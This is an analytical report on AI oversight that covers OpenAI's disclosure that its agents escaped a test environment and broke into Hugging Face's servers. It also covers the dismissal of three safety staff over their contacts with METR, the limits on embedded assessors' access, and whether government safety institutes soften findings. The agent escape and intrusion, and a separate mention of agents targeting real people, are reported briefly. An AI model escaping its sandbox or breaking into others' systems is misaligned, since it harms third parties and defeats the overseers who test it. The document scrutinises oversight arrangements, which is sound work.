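In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) credits the two organisations' work with revealing the scale of the attack and how far the agents had misbehaved.

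The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The three published a joint letter a week later, and each described on social media the reason OpenAI had given. The table draws on NPR and on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

| Former employee | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by their account | Their reply |
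|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR's investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on the Hugging Face investigation | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it |

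OpenAI rejected this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct, but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face attack. But it told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint. OpenAI shared an internal memo in which a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and denied that the company dismisses people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment.

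Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because OpenAI has not disclosed what the three did. Korbak's job was to talk to METR, but he could still have told it something he had no permission to share. According to the letter, Balesni removed sensitive details from what he shared, but he and OpenAI may have disagreed about what was sensitive. OpenAI may instead have used a vague policy to remove people whose contacts made it uncomfortable.

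The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors much narrower access. But on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that would place assessors inside the company. METR therefore kept its access after reporting on a very embarrassing incident. This is evidence that bad publicity doesn't automatically end a relationship, although OpenAI had itself asked for the investigation and would have faced heavy criticism for then excluding METR.

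The breadth of the access is more disputed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors could examine only narrow areas and that just two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo said that if an employee who was not on an approved list contacted its assessors, they would have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

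Rules like these could keep a lot of information from a government institute even if a company never formally withdrew access. The company could keep providing every model on time while its engineers stopped mentioning problems the testers had not asked about. The letter says that the dismissals had already made OpenAI's staff afraid to speak up. Employees who believe that talking to evaluators is dangerous will be careful, even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed their colleagues.

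### What a developer loses by withdrawing

A developer that withdraws access gives up free expert work. The UK institute makes this point, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes, but it has an interest in making it. The companies' behaviour is better evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave the institutes early access, then publicised the weaknesses that the testing had helped them fix. They may also hope that voluntary testing will persuade politicians that compulsory testing is unnecessary.

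However, a company that values government testing can still withdraw access from a particular institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the UK institute faces growing competition from other public bodies and from American nonprofits. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testers, it still had American ones. It lost one of several sources of advice, while the UK institute missed its chance to examine one of the most advanced models before release. Nonprofits cannot easily replace a government's classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, but the US institute can supply much of it.

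Withdrawing access is therefore likely to harm a developer most when the institute knows something no one else does, or when politicians and journalists would notice the withdrawal. The press did notice in September, but the companies followed the White House's request anyway.

### Whether dependence makes institutes deferential

An institute that fears losing access to the next model may tone down a report, delay it or decide not to write it. This can happen without any threat from the developer, whose staff may not even know they had any influence. The institute's decision depends on how likely its officials think a withdrawal is. Suppose they expect to test six more models from a company and believe that a blunt report carries a 50% risk of losing access to them all. On average, they expect to lose three models. If the true risk is 2%, the expected loss is only 0.12 of a model, and they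 may have suppressed a useful warning to avoid it.

This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In 2025 the UK institute left it to Anthropic and OpenAI to describe individual weaknesses publicly, which could be a sign of deference, but a careful security researcher would do the same while a company was fixing its product. The US institute more clearly withheld findings when it stopped publishing, but the known pressure came from its own government. The critics the Associated Press interviewed feared that the institute would tone down its findings to please the industry, but none showed that it had.

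Some evidence suggests that the UK institute can be blunt. It named Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its August incident report while it still hoped for early access to both companies' next models. On 23 October, 12 days after the Telegraph reported the reversal, it declined to endorse Anthropic's more comforting explanation of why newer models behaved better. But the agents in the August incident had targeted real people, and GitHub had helped with the clean-up, so the institute could hardly have stayed silent. A bad result known only to the institute and the developer would test the institute's independence much more.

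Outsiders would need to compare early drafts with the published versions to find out whether institutes soften their reports. An institute could make this possible without publishing secrets by recording each change a developer requests, with the reason, and letting a cleared reviewer or a parliamentary committee inspect the record. Delays would be easier to spot if the record also included the date testers first reported each serious finding.

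Compulsory powers would make the UK institute less dependent on developers, but it could also take on more work that does not require unreleased models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it help British testing firms become trusted providers, and that it develop ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. An institute with a strong reputation in those areas would have less to lose by publishing a report that a developer disliked. The new work would need technical staff, though, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching the institute's existing staff.
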